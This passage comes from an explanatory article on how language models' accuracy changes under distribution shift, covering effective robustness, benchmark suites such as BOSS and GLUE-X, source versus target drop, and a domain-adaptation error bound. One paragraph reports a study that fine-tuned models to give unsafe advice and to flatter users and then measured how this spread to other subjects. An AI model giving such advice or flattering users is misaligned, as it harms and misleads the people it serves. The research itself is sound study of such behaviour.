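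Some models deviated from the trend. XLNet lost nearly 10 F1 points on the New York Times, while BERT Large lost about 2 and other versions of XLNet also did much better. The researchers could not trace the loss to unusual punctuation or characters. Apple's entry to the MRQA competition was well above the trend and scored higher on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained only on SQuAD. Many other entries trained on the same six datasets stayed close to the trend, so the additional data alone does not explain the improvement.

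### Effective robustness

If most models follow one line, the distance from that line can be used to compare models with different in-distribution scores. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed this measure, which they called effective robustness, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* after testing 204 image classifiers.

Let x be a model's in-distribution score and y its out-of-distribution score, both as fractions between 0 and 1. The first step is to put both on the logit scale, which stretches the region near the ends much as the probit scale does:

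logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The fraction x / (1 − x) is the odds of a correct answer. The next step is to fit a straight line through a reference group of models:

logit(y) ≈ a + b · logit(x)

Converting the line back to ordinary scores gives β(x), the out-of-distribution score to expect from a model that scores x in-distribution:

β(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b · logit(x)))

Effective robustness is the vertical distance between the actual score and the expected one:

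ρ = y − β(x)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the fit gives b = 1 and a = −1.10. Since e^−1.10 is about one third, the shift divides the odds of a correct answer by three. A fine-tuned model A scores 90% in-distribution and 75% out-of-distribution. Its in-distribution odds are 9 to 1, so its expected odds after the shift are 3 to 1, or 75%, and its effective robustness is zero. A prompted model B scores 80% and 65%. Its in-distribution odds are 4 to 1, so its expected odds after the shift are 4 to 3, or 57.1%, and its effective robustness is 7.9 points. Both models drop by 15 points, but B does better than expected for a model with its in-distribution accuracy.

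Model A still scores higher on both tests, so Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, the change in out-of-distribution score from changing the model or its training. If A and B were the same pretrained model, with A fine-tuned and B prompted, switching from fine-tuning to prompting would have a relative robustness of −10 points. They consider a change useful only if its effective and relative robustness are both positive.

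Effective robustness also depends on the reference group. A score of zero means that a model is as robust as the reference models, which may all have poor robustness. For example, a model exactly on the Amazon trend has an effective robustness of zero but still does far worse than people do.

### More than 350 question-answering models

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied this measure to more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion weights. SQuAD was the in-distribution dataset. The 15 out-of-distribution datasets were the four new sets from Miller and colleagues and eleven from the MRQA competition, so most of the shifts changed the annotators and question style as well as the text. The reference line came from models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD.

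Most choices of model and training method made little difference to effective robustness:

- **Architecture.** Some transformers, such as BERT, use the words on both sides of each position, while others, such as GPT-2, use only the words before it. T5 combines the two designs. After fine-tuning with an added layer that marks where the answer starts and ends, all three kinds followed the same line.
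- **Size.** Larger versions of BERT and GPT-2 were not clearly more robust than smaller ones, which agrees with the drops that Hendrycks and colleagues reported.
- **Parameter-efficient tuning.** These methods train a small fraction of the weights, or a few added ones, and leave the rest alone. They did about as well as training every weight.
- **Robustness training.** The researchers tried RXF and FreeLB, two fine-tuning methods that other researchers had designed to improve generalization. Neither helped noticeably.

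Prompted models, whether given zero, one or four demonstrations from SQuAD, were clearly above the line, meaning they did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score would. But the prompted models had lower SQuAD scores. The best fine-tuned model led the best model using in-context learning by more than 10 points on SQuAD and roughly tied it on the other datasets.

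Among models fine-tuned on only a few examples, those with the added answer-marking layer stayed near the line, while those that wrote out their answers as text, as they had learned to do in pretraining, were above it. GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, which each have more than a billion weights, were the most robust of the models that wrote out their answers. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that answering this way preserves some of the robustness that the model had before fine-tuning.

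The researchers then fine-tuned GPT models on different numbers of SQuAD examples. Going from 16 to 1,024 examples raised SQuAD scores and lowered effective robustness. Accuracy on other text did not necessarily fall, because effective robustness also declines when scores on other text rise by less than the line predicts. SQuAD examples may teach conventions that help mainly on SQuAD, such as how much detail to include in an answer. Miller and colleagues mention that people need practice to learn this convention.

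Results varied across the 15 datasets included in the averages. On SearchQA, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with snippets from Google search results, most prompted models were no more robust than fine-tuned ones. The exceptions were GPT-J and the version of OPT with 175 billion weights, two of the larger models. On a few datasets, the trend was not a single straight line.

The published figures may understate the effective robustness of in-context learning. To fit the demonstrations into the prompt, Awadalla and colleagues cut each test passage to 200 tokens. According to Fisch and colleagues, SQuAD passages average 137 tokens, but SearchQA passages average 749 and film plots 681. The cut must have removed some answers from the longer passages and few from SQuAD, which would lower the out-of-distribution scores of in-context learning in particular.

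### The limits of comparing unmatched models

Among the 350 models, a prompted model and a fine-tuned one with the same SQuAD score usually also differ in size, architecture and pretraining text, so a difference in their robustness does not show that prompting caused it. Awadalla and colleagues acknowledge this problem for some of their comparisons. The architectures they compared were pretrained on different text, and the two most robust GPT models were also the two largest models in their few-example experiments, so either size or architecture could be responsible.

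The line is also only a correlation. Models with higher SQuAD scores tend to have higher scores on other test sets, but a developer who raises one model's SQuAD score cannot count on the same gain there. The experiment with 16 to 1,024 examples is a counterexample. It is stronger evidence than the rest of the study because it varied only the amount of SQuAD data, not the model.

The trend can even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits whose color was a spurious cue for the correct label. When some training labels were wrong and the classifiers learned to reproduce those errors, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower accuracy on digits where color was a weaker cue. The usual positive trend returned when the labels were correct or training stopped early enough. Text datasets also contain wrong labels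 and spurious cues, but this experiment does not show how often the two combine to reverse the trend.

### Newer models

Later work found a similar trend in newer models. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), Saxena, Kim and colleagues used SQuAD to fine-tune OPT, several GPT models, Llama 2 and two chat models built on Llama, then tested them on the four new test sets of Miller and colleagues. The models all followed the same line, although their pretraining text differed. Models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, another NLI dataset, also followed a single line. This surprised the researchers, because image models with different pretraining data often follow different lines. They suspect that the language models' pretraining text was more alike than it seemed.

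They also used the trend to estimate accuracy on new text that nobody has labeled. Their method uses how often two models give the same answer, which can be measured without knowing the correct one. When accuracy on the old and new text follows a line, agreement between pairs of models usually follows nearly the same line. A developer can fit the line to the agreement rates, then use it to convert each model's known SQuAD score into an estimate for the new text. On Reddit and Amazon, the estimates differed from the true scores by about 4% on average, while the best method based on models' confidence had errors of 7% to 9%. The method was not reliable for pretrained models used zero-shot.

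The trend can also hold for behavior other than accuracy. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave it on others, such as home repairs. On the probit scale, the rates for medicine and home repairs followed one line across all five models, with an R² of 0.97. Changing the learning rate or training length mostly moved models along this line.

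Mukherjee and colleagues did find one training choice that changed the trend line. Unsafe advice spread less to other subjects when they trained only three layers near the model's output than when they trained three layers near the input. For medicine and home repairs, the slope was 0.37 with the layers near the output and 0.63 with those near the input. Applying LoRA, a popular parameter-efficient method, to all layers made little difference, much as Awadalla and colleagues had found for accuracy. Which layers the training changes may therefore matter more than how many weights it changes. However, measuring unsafe advice is very different from measuring correct answers, and the pattern did not appear when Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to flatter the user.

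A model above the line on one test set may not be above it on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models on small samples of MNLI or SNLI and tested them repeatedly during training on seven other datasets. For each dataset d, they predicted the out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score and kept the difference:

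e_d = actual score on d − predicted score on d

This measure is a form of effective robustness that uses stages of training instead of a reference group of models. If robustness were a general property, the differences for two datasets should rise and fall together. They did for some pairs of datasets but moved in opposite directions for others, and the pattern for the same pair could differ between models. Each combination of model and training data had only three training runs, so some of the inconsistency may be noise. Final scores also varied widely between test sets. The largest OPT model, trained on 128 SNLI examples, scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI, but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%.

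## Benchmark suites selected for difficulty

By 2022, fine-tuned transformers lost little accuracy on several standard tests of generalization, including the film and restaurant reviews that Hendrycks and colleagues had used. Yuan and colleagues surveyed earlier studies and argued that most of the shifts in them were too mild to measure robustness accurately. In their tests, a T5 model trained on MNLI scored 89.40% on MNLI and 87.32% on SNLI, whose premises are image captions. When nearly every model does well on both the original and the shifted data, researchers cannot tell whether a new method helps. Several groups therefore assembled benchmark suites (fixed collections of training and test data) with harder shifts.

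### WILDS and GLUE-X

WILDS, a suite of image and text datasets published in 2021, includes a set of Amazon reviews. Models train on reviews by some people and are tested on reviews from the same site by others.

Another WILDS dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments that a model must label as toxic or not. Yu and colleagues explain that the label is correlated with the demographic groups a comment mentions, such as a gender or race. A model can therefore learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. WILDS tests for this with worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across all combinations of label and group mentioned. A classifier that is right on 92% of all comments but on only 60% of the harmless ones that mention women scores at most 60%. Because the comments all come from one source, CivilComments tests whether a model relies on spurious cues rather than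 whether it generalizes to a new domain.

High overall accuracy and high worst-group accuracy can require different amounts of training. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that when BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, was fine-tuned on CivilComments, the two scores usually peaked at different points in training. The conflict between them was minimal when the researchers froze BERT-tiny and trained only a linear classifier on its output.

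*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended GLUE, a popular set of language-understanding tasks. It kept the training data for eight tasks and added 15 test datasets from other sources. Models trained on SST-2, for example, had to classify reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart.

The 19 fine-tuned models scored an average of 20.05% lower, in relative terms, on the new datasets than on GLUE, with drops ranging from 14.6 to 18.3 points. The best model, ELECTRA-large, averaged 89.18 on GLUE and 74.62 on the new datasets. People who had seen instructions and a few GLUE examples averaged 87.10 on GLUE and 80.14 on the new datasets.

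Almost half of the gap between ELECTRA-large and people on the new datasets comes from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. The model scored 37.85 there (a correlation multiplied by 100), while people scored 58.98. On sentiment, the model scored 94.67% and people 92.36%, so the GLUE-X sentiment shifts were already easy. Yuan and colleagues also object that GLUE-X selected its datasets mainly by popularity, without a systematic procedure.

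### How BOSS was built

Yuan and colleagues' own suite, BOSS, covers sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, NLI, extractive question answering and named-entity recognition (NER), which finds names in text and sorts them into types such as person or location. Each of the five tasks has one dataset for training and three for out-of-distribution testing, twenty in total.

The training dataset had to be large and varied. The test datasets had to come from different sources, resemble the training data as little as possible and cause a large drop in performance. For sentiment, the candidates were Amazon, DSC, DynaSent, IMDb, SemEval, SST and Yelp. The researchers chose Amazon for training because it has many reviews of 29 kinds of product. DSC also consists of Amazon reviews, so testing on it would not have added a new source.

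To compare the candidates, the researchers used SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a vector. If a and b are the average vectors of two datasets, their similarity is

sim = 100 · (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A similarity of 100 means that the average vectors point in the same direction. SST and IMDb, which both contain film reviews, had a similarity of 84.62, so including both would have tested nearly the same shift twice. A T5-large model trained on Amazon scored 92.69% on IMDb and 75.16% on SST, and the researchers kept SST because it was harder. They also kept SemEval and DynaSent, where the model scored 49.90% and 47.38%.

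Some of the difference between SST and IMDb comes from their labels. IMDb has no neutral reviews. SST has sentiment scores from 0 to 1, and the researchers treated the middle fifth of that range as neutral. Selecting datasets by how much performance drops on them can therefore favor those whose neutral class poorly matches Amazon's three-star reviews.

The table shows the full suite, with F1 for NER and question answering and accuracy for the other tasks.

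| Task | Training data | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon reviews (90.94) | SST, film reviews (75.16); SemEval, tweets (49.90); DynaSent, mixed sentences (47.38) |
| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments, online comments (87.15) | ToxiGen, machine-generated statements (68.83); Implicit Hate, tweets (63.77); AdvCivil, altered comments (57.47) |
| NLI | MNLI, written and spoken English (89.40) | WANLI, pairs written by people and AI (63.32); ContractNLI, contracts (37.06); ANLI, adversarial pairs (36.19) |
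| NER | Few-NERD, Wikipedia (79.89) | CoNLL, Reuters news (69.10); E-NER, legal text (48.01); WNUT, social media (45.45) |
| Extractive question answering | SQuAD, Wikipedia (93.14) | NewsQA, CNN articles (63.77); AdvQA, adversarial questions (51.19); SearchQA, search results (37.47) |

The toxicity figures are less certain than the rest because another table in the first preprint lists 88.63, 65.74, 62.29 and 50.67 for what should be the same results.

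The researchers applied the similarity rule inconsistently. They rejected two toxicity datasets as too close to Civil Comments, with similarities of 79.60 and 76.20, but kept AdvCivil at 95.17. They also kept WANLI, with a similarity of 85.23 to MNLI, and AdvQA, with a similarity of 96.29 to SQuAD. They kept these three because they are similar by design, as their creators built them from the training dataset or its source material.

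Similarity was also a poor guide to difficulty. Among the question-answering candidates, the four new test sets by Miller and colleagues, taken together, had the lowest similarity to SQuAD (42.83), but T5 scored 89.02 F1 on them, its best result on any candidate. Yuan and colleagues left them out as the least challenging, although they best isolate the effect of a change of text because Miller and colleagues had repeated SQuAD's procedure.

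### Three relations between the scores

Earlier work had found that out-of-distribution scores often rise linearly with in-distribution scores. To test this on BOSS, Yuan and colleagues produced models of varying quality by changing model size, number of training examples, length of training and number of weights trained. They plotted the two scores against each other and found three common patterns.

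In NER, the two scores rose together **linearly**. Sentiment also counts as linear, although its scores followed two lines, a flatter one mainly for the smallest T5 and a steeper one for the larger models.

In question answering, the out-of-distribution score rose slowly at first and then much faster. This change was sharpest on SearchQA. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn spurious cues that help only on SQuAD, and later learn more general knowledge of the task.

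In NLI, the out-of-distribution score followed a V shape, first falling as the MNLI score rose and then recovering. The proposed cause is an easier "distractor task", such as detecting whether the premise and hypothesis share words. A middling model may do this task better than a weak one, and so make more errors where it gives the wrong answer. A strong model can learn the real task instead.

The bend may appear simply because the researchers plotted plain percentages. Suppose a shift always divides the odds of a correct answer by ten. In-distribution scores of 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% then become 9%, 29%, 47% and 66%. Between 50% and 80%, each additional in-distribution point adds about 0.65 points on the new data, but between 90% and 95% it adds about 3.6. The curve steepens even though the shift's effect on the odds is constant, and it is a straight line on the logit scale. A change in what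 the model learns is possible but not needed to explain the pattern.

A change of scale cannot produce a V, but the evidence for that pattern has other weaknesses. The T5 model in the table above scored only 36% to 37% on ANLI and ContractNLI, where random guessing among three labels would give about 33%. The researchers also removed outliers by hand before fitting the lines. Some of their points come from partly trained models, whose scores can be unstable. When Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned OPT on small samples of NLI data, its out-of-distribution scores often fluctuated during training, though OLMo2's were fairly steady.

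Models that did better on Civil Comments did worse on AdvCivil, a relationship that fits none of the three patterns. Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil by adding typos and distracting sentences to comments, then had three annotators remove items that no longer made sense or no longer matched their label. They suggest that models become more accurate on Civil Comments partly by relying on spurious cues, which the alterations remove.

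The negative relation could also arise without spurious cues if the toxicity datasets contain different proportions of toxic comments. In *SAFT*, Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues (2024) report that T5-large scored 14.90% on Civil Comments and 79.47% on AdvCivil before fine-tuning. A model that almost always answers "toxic" would get about these scores if about 15% of Civil Comments and 80% of AdvCivil were toxic. With those proportions, making a model answer "benign" more often would tend to raise its score on Civil Comments and lower it on AdvCivil.

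### Attempts to improve the scores

Yuan and colleagues also used BOSS to test five methods other researchers proposed for making models more robust. The last column below gives the average of the published changes relative to plain fine-tuning.

| Method | What it does during training | Average change on OOD datasets, in points |
|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | Disturbs the word vectors slightly, in the direction that increases the error | +0.9 |
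| Label smoothing | Trains the model toward less than full certainty | −0.2 |
| Focal loss | Gives more weight to examples with a low probability for the correct label | −0.4 |
| EDA | Adds copies of the training texts with some words changed, moved or deleted | −1.9 |
| Ensemble | Pairs the model with a weaker one that is meant to absorb the spurious cues | −10.5 |

The first three averages cover all fifteen datasets. The ensemble applied only to the nine datasets for sentiment, toxicity and NLI. The EDA average also leaves out toxicity, because the published EDA figures for that task are identical to those for plain fine-tuning and may be a copying error.

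Yuan and colleagues conclude that none of the methods offers a significant improvement. FreeLB helped on more than half the datasets, but its largest gain, 6.1 points, was on AdvCivil, and without that dataset its average gain was about 0.5 points. Awadalla and colleagues had also found no noticeable benefit from FreeLB in question answering.

Later methods achieved somewhat larger gains. SAFT, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, first measures how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the average error on the training data. It then fine-tunes only the weights with the strongest effect, between 0.025% and 0.05% of the total on BOSS. This is meant to preserve general knowledge from pretraining that full fine-tuning might overwrite. On all five tasks, average out-of-distribution scores were 1.4 to 2.1 points higher than with full fine-tuning.

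These gains are probably overstated, because Nguyen and colleagues report the best out-of-distribution results across several settings. A developer without labeled data from the new source could not choose the setting that way. Yu and colleagues warn that such selection makes comparisons between methods unfair.

The averages also hide losses on individual datasets. In NLI, SAFT raised the score on ContractNLI from 38.79% to 57.44% but lowered the scores on ANLI and WANLI by 6.9 and 5.8 points. In toxicity detection, the whole average gain came from AdvCivil, while scores on the other two datasets fell. A model that stays closer to its pretrained state may answer "toxic" more often, which would help on AdvCivil if most of the comments in that dataset are toxic.

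Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and rewrites its input. In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) gave a language model 16 unlabeled texts from the training data and asked it to rewrite each test input in their style. The classifier then labeled the original and four rewrites, and the researchers combined the five predictions. They also tried paraphrasing without the sample texts. The table shows average accuracy on the BOSS test datasets.

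| Classifier | Sentiment: original / rewritten | Toxicity: original / rewritten | Toxicity: paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52.05 / 57.17 | 53.88 / 61.06 | 64.67 |
| T5-large | 58.09 / 59.75 | 58.83 / 63.83 | 67.20 |
| Falcon-7B, prompted | 46.77 / 43.79 | 59.11 / 58.11 | 58.90 |

Rewriting helped the two fine-tuned classifiers but not Falcon, a larger model that received labeled examples in its prompt. Even BERT's gain on sentiment recovered only about five of the 38 points it had lost relative to Amazon reviews. For toxicity, rewriting improved BERT's accuracy only on harmless comments. Prompting the rewriting model to detect toxicity itself gave 71.76%, better than any of the classifiers, so rewriting was hard to justify for that task.

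### Does selection exaggerate the problem?

Choosing test datasets because they cause large drops guarantees that the suite will show them. The candidates that Yuan and colleagues rejected give some idea of how much this matters. The following averages cover the four tasks for which their published scores for all candidates are available here.

| Task | Candidates | Average drop, all candidates | Average drop, selected datasets |
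|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 7 | 14.9 | 23.8 |
| NLI | 7 | 26.5 | 43.9 |
| NER | 4 | 22.6 | 25.7 |
| Extractive question answering | 7 | 28.4 | 42.3 |

For every task except NER, the three selected datasets were the three with the lowest scores. Selection increased the average drop by about 9 points in toxicity detection, 14 in question answering and 17 in NLI. The candidates are not a random sample of text, so the smaller average drops across all candidates are not a good estimate of what a typical user should expect. These averages also mix datasets with different numbers of labels, and a dataset can be hard even for a model trained on it.

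Selecting for difficulty is reasonable when the purpose is to compare methods, because an easy test leaves little room for improvement. But Yuan and colleagues chose the BOSS datasets mainly using T5's scores, and then used T5 in many of their experiments. A different model, such as one of the large prompted models they also tested, may score higher than T5 on BOSS partly because its weaknesses are different, even if it would be no more robust on a fresh sample of datasets.

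Adversarial data is a more serious problem for measuring the effect of a new domain. Yuan and colleagues sought an adversarial dataset for each language-understanding task. AdvQA contains questions based on SQuAD that people wrote to fool models. Its text is therefore very familiar to a model trained on SQuAD, yet T5 lost 42 points on it. T5 lost only four points on the passages of Miller and colleagues, which are much less similar to SQuAD. In this comparison, how people wrote the questions mattered far more than where the passages came from.

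Potts and colleagues built DynaSent from naturally occurring sentences and sentences that people wrote on Dynabench, a platform where contributors create examples with a model in the loop. Five crowdworkers checked the label of each of the dataset's 121,634 sentences. The researchers designed the development and test sets so that even their best models would perform at chance. T5's low score after training on Amazon reviews therefore reflects this design as well as any change in vocabulary, topic or style.

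O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the BOSS datasets may include difficult in-distribution examples. In a more controlled test, they rewrote news articles to resemble social media posts and kept the topic labels. BERT's accuracy fell from 94.43% to 88.57% and T5's from 94.87% to 88.99%, about six points each. A marked change of style therefore need not cause a drop of 30 or 40 points. The test does not show how much of the drops on BOSS comes from style, because the task was easier than sentiment analysis and a machine wrote the posts.

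A dataset that causes a larger drop in performance is not necessarily better at exposing a particular weakness. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared results on out-of-distribution question-answering datasets with known cases where models rely on spurious cues, and found that the datasets differed greatly in how well they measured robustness to those cues. To find out whether a model depends on word overlap, for instance, researchers need a test that isolates it.

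## Training and testing on every pair of domains

Suppose a classifier scores 90 on the domain it was trained on and 75 on another. It may have transferred badly, or the second domain may be harder for any model, even one trained on it. Miller and colleagues used human scores to tell these cases apart. Another way is to train a second model on the new domain. If that model also scores 75, training on different text did not lower the first model's score.

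*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tests detectors that use features such as sentence length and vocabulary to tell AI-written text from human writing. A detector trained on the PAN CLEF benchmark scored an F1 of 96.94 on it and 67.23 on another benchmark, COLING, a fall of about 30 points. Detectors trained on COLING reached only about 80 on COLING itself, so roughly 17 of the 30 points reflect a harder benchmark and 13 reflect training on a different benchmark. These detectors are simple classifiers without pretraining, but the same calculation applies to language models.

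### Source drop and target drop

Calderon and colleagues turned this comparison into a general method. For a source domain S and a target domain T, it needs three scores:

- SS, the score of a model trained and tested on S;
- ST, the score of the same model tested on T;
- TT, the score of a model trained and tested on T.

Three differences follow from them:

source drop: SD = SS − ST

target drop: TD = TT − ST

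in-domain difference: IDD = SS − TT

The source drop is the ordinary drop used in most studies. Adding and subtracting TT shows how the three are related:

SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT)

SD = TD + IDD

The source drop is thus the loss from training the model on another domain plus the difference between the two domains' in-domain scores. Calderon and colleagues illustrate the possible combinations with three domains, A, B and C. The scores below are invented to illustrate the same combinations.

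| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 75 | 80 |
| B | 82 | 74 | 78 |
| C | 91 | 70 | 86 |

| Shift | Source drop | Target drop | In-domain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A to B | 15 | −1 | 16 |
| B to A | −8 | 8 | −16 |
| C to A | −5 | −1 | −4 |
| B to C | −4 | 8 | −12 |
| C to B | 16 | 4 | 12 |

From A to C, both drops are positive. The model loses 10 points, and a model trained on C would do 6 points better.

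From A to B, the source drop is 15 points, but the target drop is −1. A developer who saw only the fall from 90 to 75 might pay people to label text from B, but a model trained on B would score 74, one point lower than the model trained on A.

The move from B to A is the easiest to misjudge, because the score rises from 74 to 82. Domain A is much easier, though, and a model trained on it scores 90 there, so the model trained on B falls 8 points short, which the source drop doesn't show.

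Both drops are negative when the model is trained on C and tested on A. Domain A is easier, and the model trained on C does slightly better on it than the model trained on A. This could happen if C had more training examples or more accurate labels.

Testing every pair in both directions also makes the average source drop equal the average target drop, which is 4 points in this example. The in-domain difference is 16 from A to B and −16 from B to A, so these differences cancel in the average. In a study that trains on only one domain, the two averages can differ, and the average source drop can be high just because the test domains are hard.

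### The film reviews measured again

Hendrycks and colleagues trained and tested models on both SST-2 and IMDb film reviews, which is enough to calculate target drops. The table shows the drops for models trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb.

| Model | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 6.8 | 12.0 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 3.8 | 10.0 |
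| BERT Base | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| BERT Large | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| RoBERTa | 2.8 | 1.5 |

The ConvNet has a smaller source drop than either version of BERT, but its target drop is more than twice as large as theirs. Its source drop is small because it scored only 84.8 on SST-2 and 81.0 on IMDb. With IMDb training, it could have reached 91.0 on IMDb. Every pretrained transformer in the table has a smaller target drop than every older model, so the target drops are stronger evidence for pretraining than the source drops.

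### Results for fine-tuned models

Calderon and colleagues assembled a benchmark of seven tasks with five or six domains each, which gives 20 or 30 ordered pairs of training and test domains per task. They tested 21 models, some fine-tuned and some prompted with a few examples, across more than 14,000 domain shifts. The fine-tuned models did best in-domain, but the prompted ones often scored higher across domains.

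DeBERTa-large, a Microsoft transformer in the BERT family, was one of the fine-tuned models. The table compares its average drops with those of T5 on BOSS, the suite that Yuan and colleagues selected for difficulty.

| Task | DeBERTa-large, average drop | T5 on BOSS, average source drop |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 2.11 | 33.5 |
| NLI | 1.51 | 43.9 |
| Question answering | 0.44 | 42.3 |
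| Aspect-based sentiment | 21.80 | not included |

Differences between the models are unlikely to explain gaps of 30 to 40 points. BOSS has one training dataset per task, so differences in difficulty between datasets do not cancel out. Calderon and colleagues also changed the domain without looking for the hardest examples. For a developer moving a sentiment classifier from one kind of review to another, their figure is probably the better guide.

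Aspect-based sentiment is the exception. In this task, a model must find each thing a review comments on and judge the opinion of it. In "the battery lasts but the screen is dim", the battery gets a positive label and the screen a negative one. Reviews of different products use similar words for praise and complaint but comment on different things, so a model trained on restaurant reviews has had no examples of batteries or screens marked as aspects. Differences in labeling may also contribute, since the domains for this task come from several datasets whose annotators may have disagreed about what counts as an aspect.

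In most of the seven tasks, differences between the domains' own scores explained most of the variation in source drop, so a large source drop often reflected a harder target domain. The models could still have lost performance in transfer. In the invented example above, the in-domain difference accounts for 91% of the variation in source drop (R² = 0.91), yet the average target drop is 4 points and the worst is 8. If every target drop were 20 points, R² would be 1, because the source drop would always be the in-domain difference plus 20.

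### Larger losses between separate datasets

Averages also hide the worst cases, and a developer usually has to handle one particular change of domain. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on ten datasets of social-media text in five languages. Different groups had collected and labeled most of the datasets. The researchers fine-tuned two multilingual transformers, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, on each dataset and tested them on the others. The models had to classify each text as expressing joy, sadness, anger or fear. Both had already learned to recognize emotions, tabularisai from machine-written examples and XLM-EMO from human-written ones. XLM-EMO's results cover only eight datasets because its earlier training data included the other two.

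The average target drop in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four emotions, was 16.3 points for tabularisai and 9.5 for XLM-EMO. For tabularisai, the drop ranged from 9.7 points on Italian online comments to 26.1 on GoEmotions, which contains English Reddit posts. These figures are averages over nine training datasets, so some individual shifts must have been worse.

The datasets also differed greatly in difficulty. When trained and tested on the same dataset, tabularisai scored 82.0 on Spanish tweets but 51.2 on German Facebook posts. A model trained on the tweets and tested on the Facebook posts would therefore have a source drop of 30.8 points even if it did as well as a model trained on the posts. In the other direction, a model could gain 30.8 points with no target drop. The 51.2 is also unreliable, because only one German test text expressed fear and the F1 for that class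 depended on a single answer.

Fine-tuning a model on one dataset sometimes lowered its scores on others. XLM-EMO averaged 61.6 before fine-tuning and 59.6 afterward on datasets it had not been fine-tuned on, while tabularisai's average rose from 52.5 to 55.3. XLM-EMO had already been trained on human-written emotion data in 19 languages, so fine-tuning on a single narrow dataset perhaps added less and overwrote more of what it had learned.

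### A bound on the error in a new domain

These experiments measure the loss after the fact. A well-known theorem from before the era of pretrained transformers limits how large it can be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h chosen from a set H of possible classifiers, such as all those that add up weighted word counts. The task has two labels. If ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on the source and target domains, then

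ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ

The full theorem has another term for sampling error, which shrinks as the amount of unlabeled text from the two domains grows.

The first term, the source error, is what ordinary testing measures. The second depends on the divergence between the domains:

d(S,T) = 2 · max |P_S(h₁ ≠ h₂) − P_T(h₁ ≠ h₂)|

Here h₁ and h₂ are any two classifiers in H, P_S(h₁ ≠ h₂) is the share of source texts on which they disagree, and the maximum is over all such pairs. Two classifiers might agree on nearly all reviews of kitchen goods but disagree on many reviews of novels. Kitchen reviews alone would then give little reason to prefer one over the other, and the wrong choice would cause many errors on novels. The divergence measures the largest difference between the two domains in how often a pair of classifiers disagrees.

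The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best joint classifier h*, the one in H with the lowest total error on both domains:

λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*)

λ is large when no single classifier works well on both domains, as would happen with many phrases like "it doesn't run", whose correct label depends on the product.

The bound follows from three facts. On the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most ½ d(S,T) higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

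For example, suppose the source error is 10%, half the divergence is 12 percentage points, and the best joint classifier misclassifies 2% of the source texts and 4% of the target texts. The target error is then at most 10 + 12 + (2 + 4) = 28%.

When scores are accuracies, ε_T(h) − ε_S(h) is the source drop, so the bound can be rewritten as

SD ≤ ½ d(S,T) + λ

It thus limits the source drop, including the part due to the target domain being harder. If many target texts have ambiguous labels, even h* makes errors on them and λ rises, although a model trained on the target domain would also make errors on them.

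### What pretraining could change

Pretraining could lower all three terms. It usually reduces the source error. It could reduce λ by supplying features that work in both domains, such as one that indicates whether a phrase expresses approval. It could also reduce the divergence if the classifier's input vectors for "gripping plot" and "sturdy handle" are close together, because classifiers that agree on one phrase would then tend to agree on the other.

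A model that gave every text the same vector would make the domains look identical, but it would also discard the information needed for the task, so λ would be large. When a whole network is fine-tuned, H includes a huge variety of classifiers, and some pair of them will probably agree on nearly all the source texts and disagree on nearly all the target texts. Half the divergence would then be close to 1, and the bound would permit an error rate of 100%. The theorem helps explain why performance could drop in a new domain, but it gives no useful estimate of DeBERTa's small drops.

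The bound was too loose for numerical estimates even with much simpler classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues tested its main ideas on Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, using classifiers based on counts of words and word pairs. To estimate the divergence, they trained another classifier to tell which domain a review came from. The easier this is, the further apart the domains are. With clothing as the target, the estimated distance from books or DVDs was alone well above ½, so the bound would allow an error rate worse than guessing. Even so, classifiers trained on more distant domains had higher error on clothing reviews.

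They left λ out of their estimate because a classifier that weights words of praise positively and words of complaint negatively should work for every product. In general, though, calculating λ requires labeled text from the target domain.

### How well divergence predicts the drop

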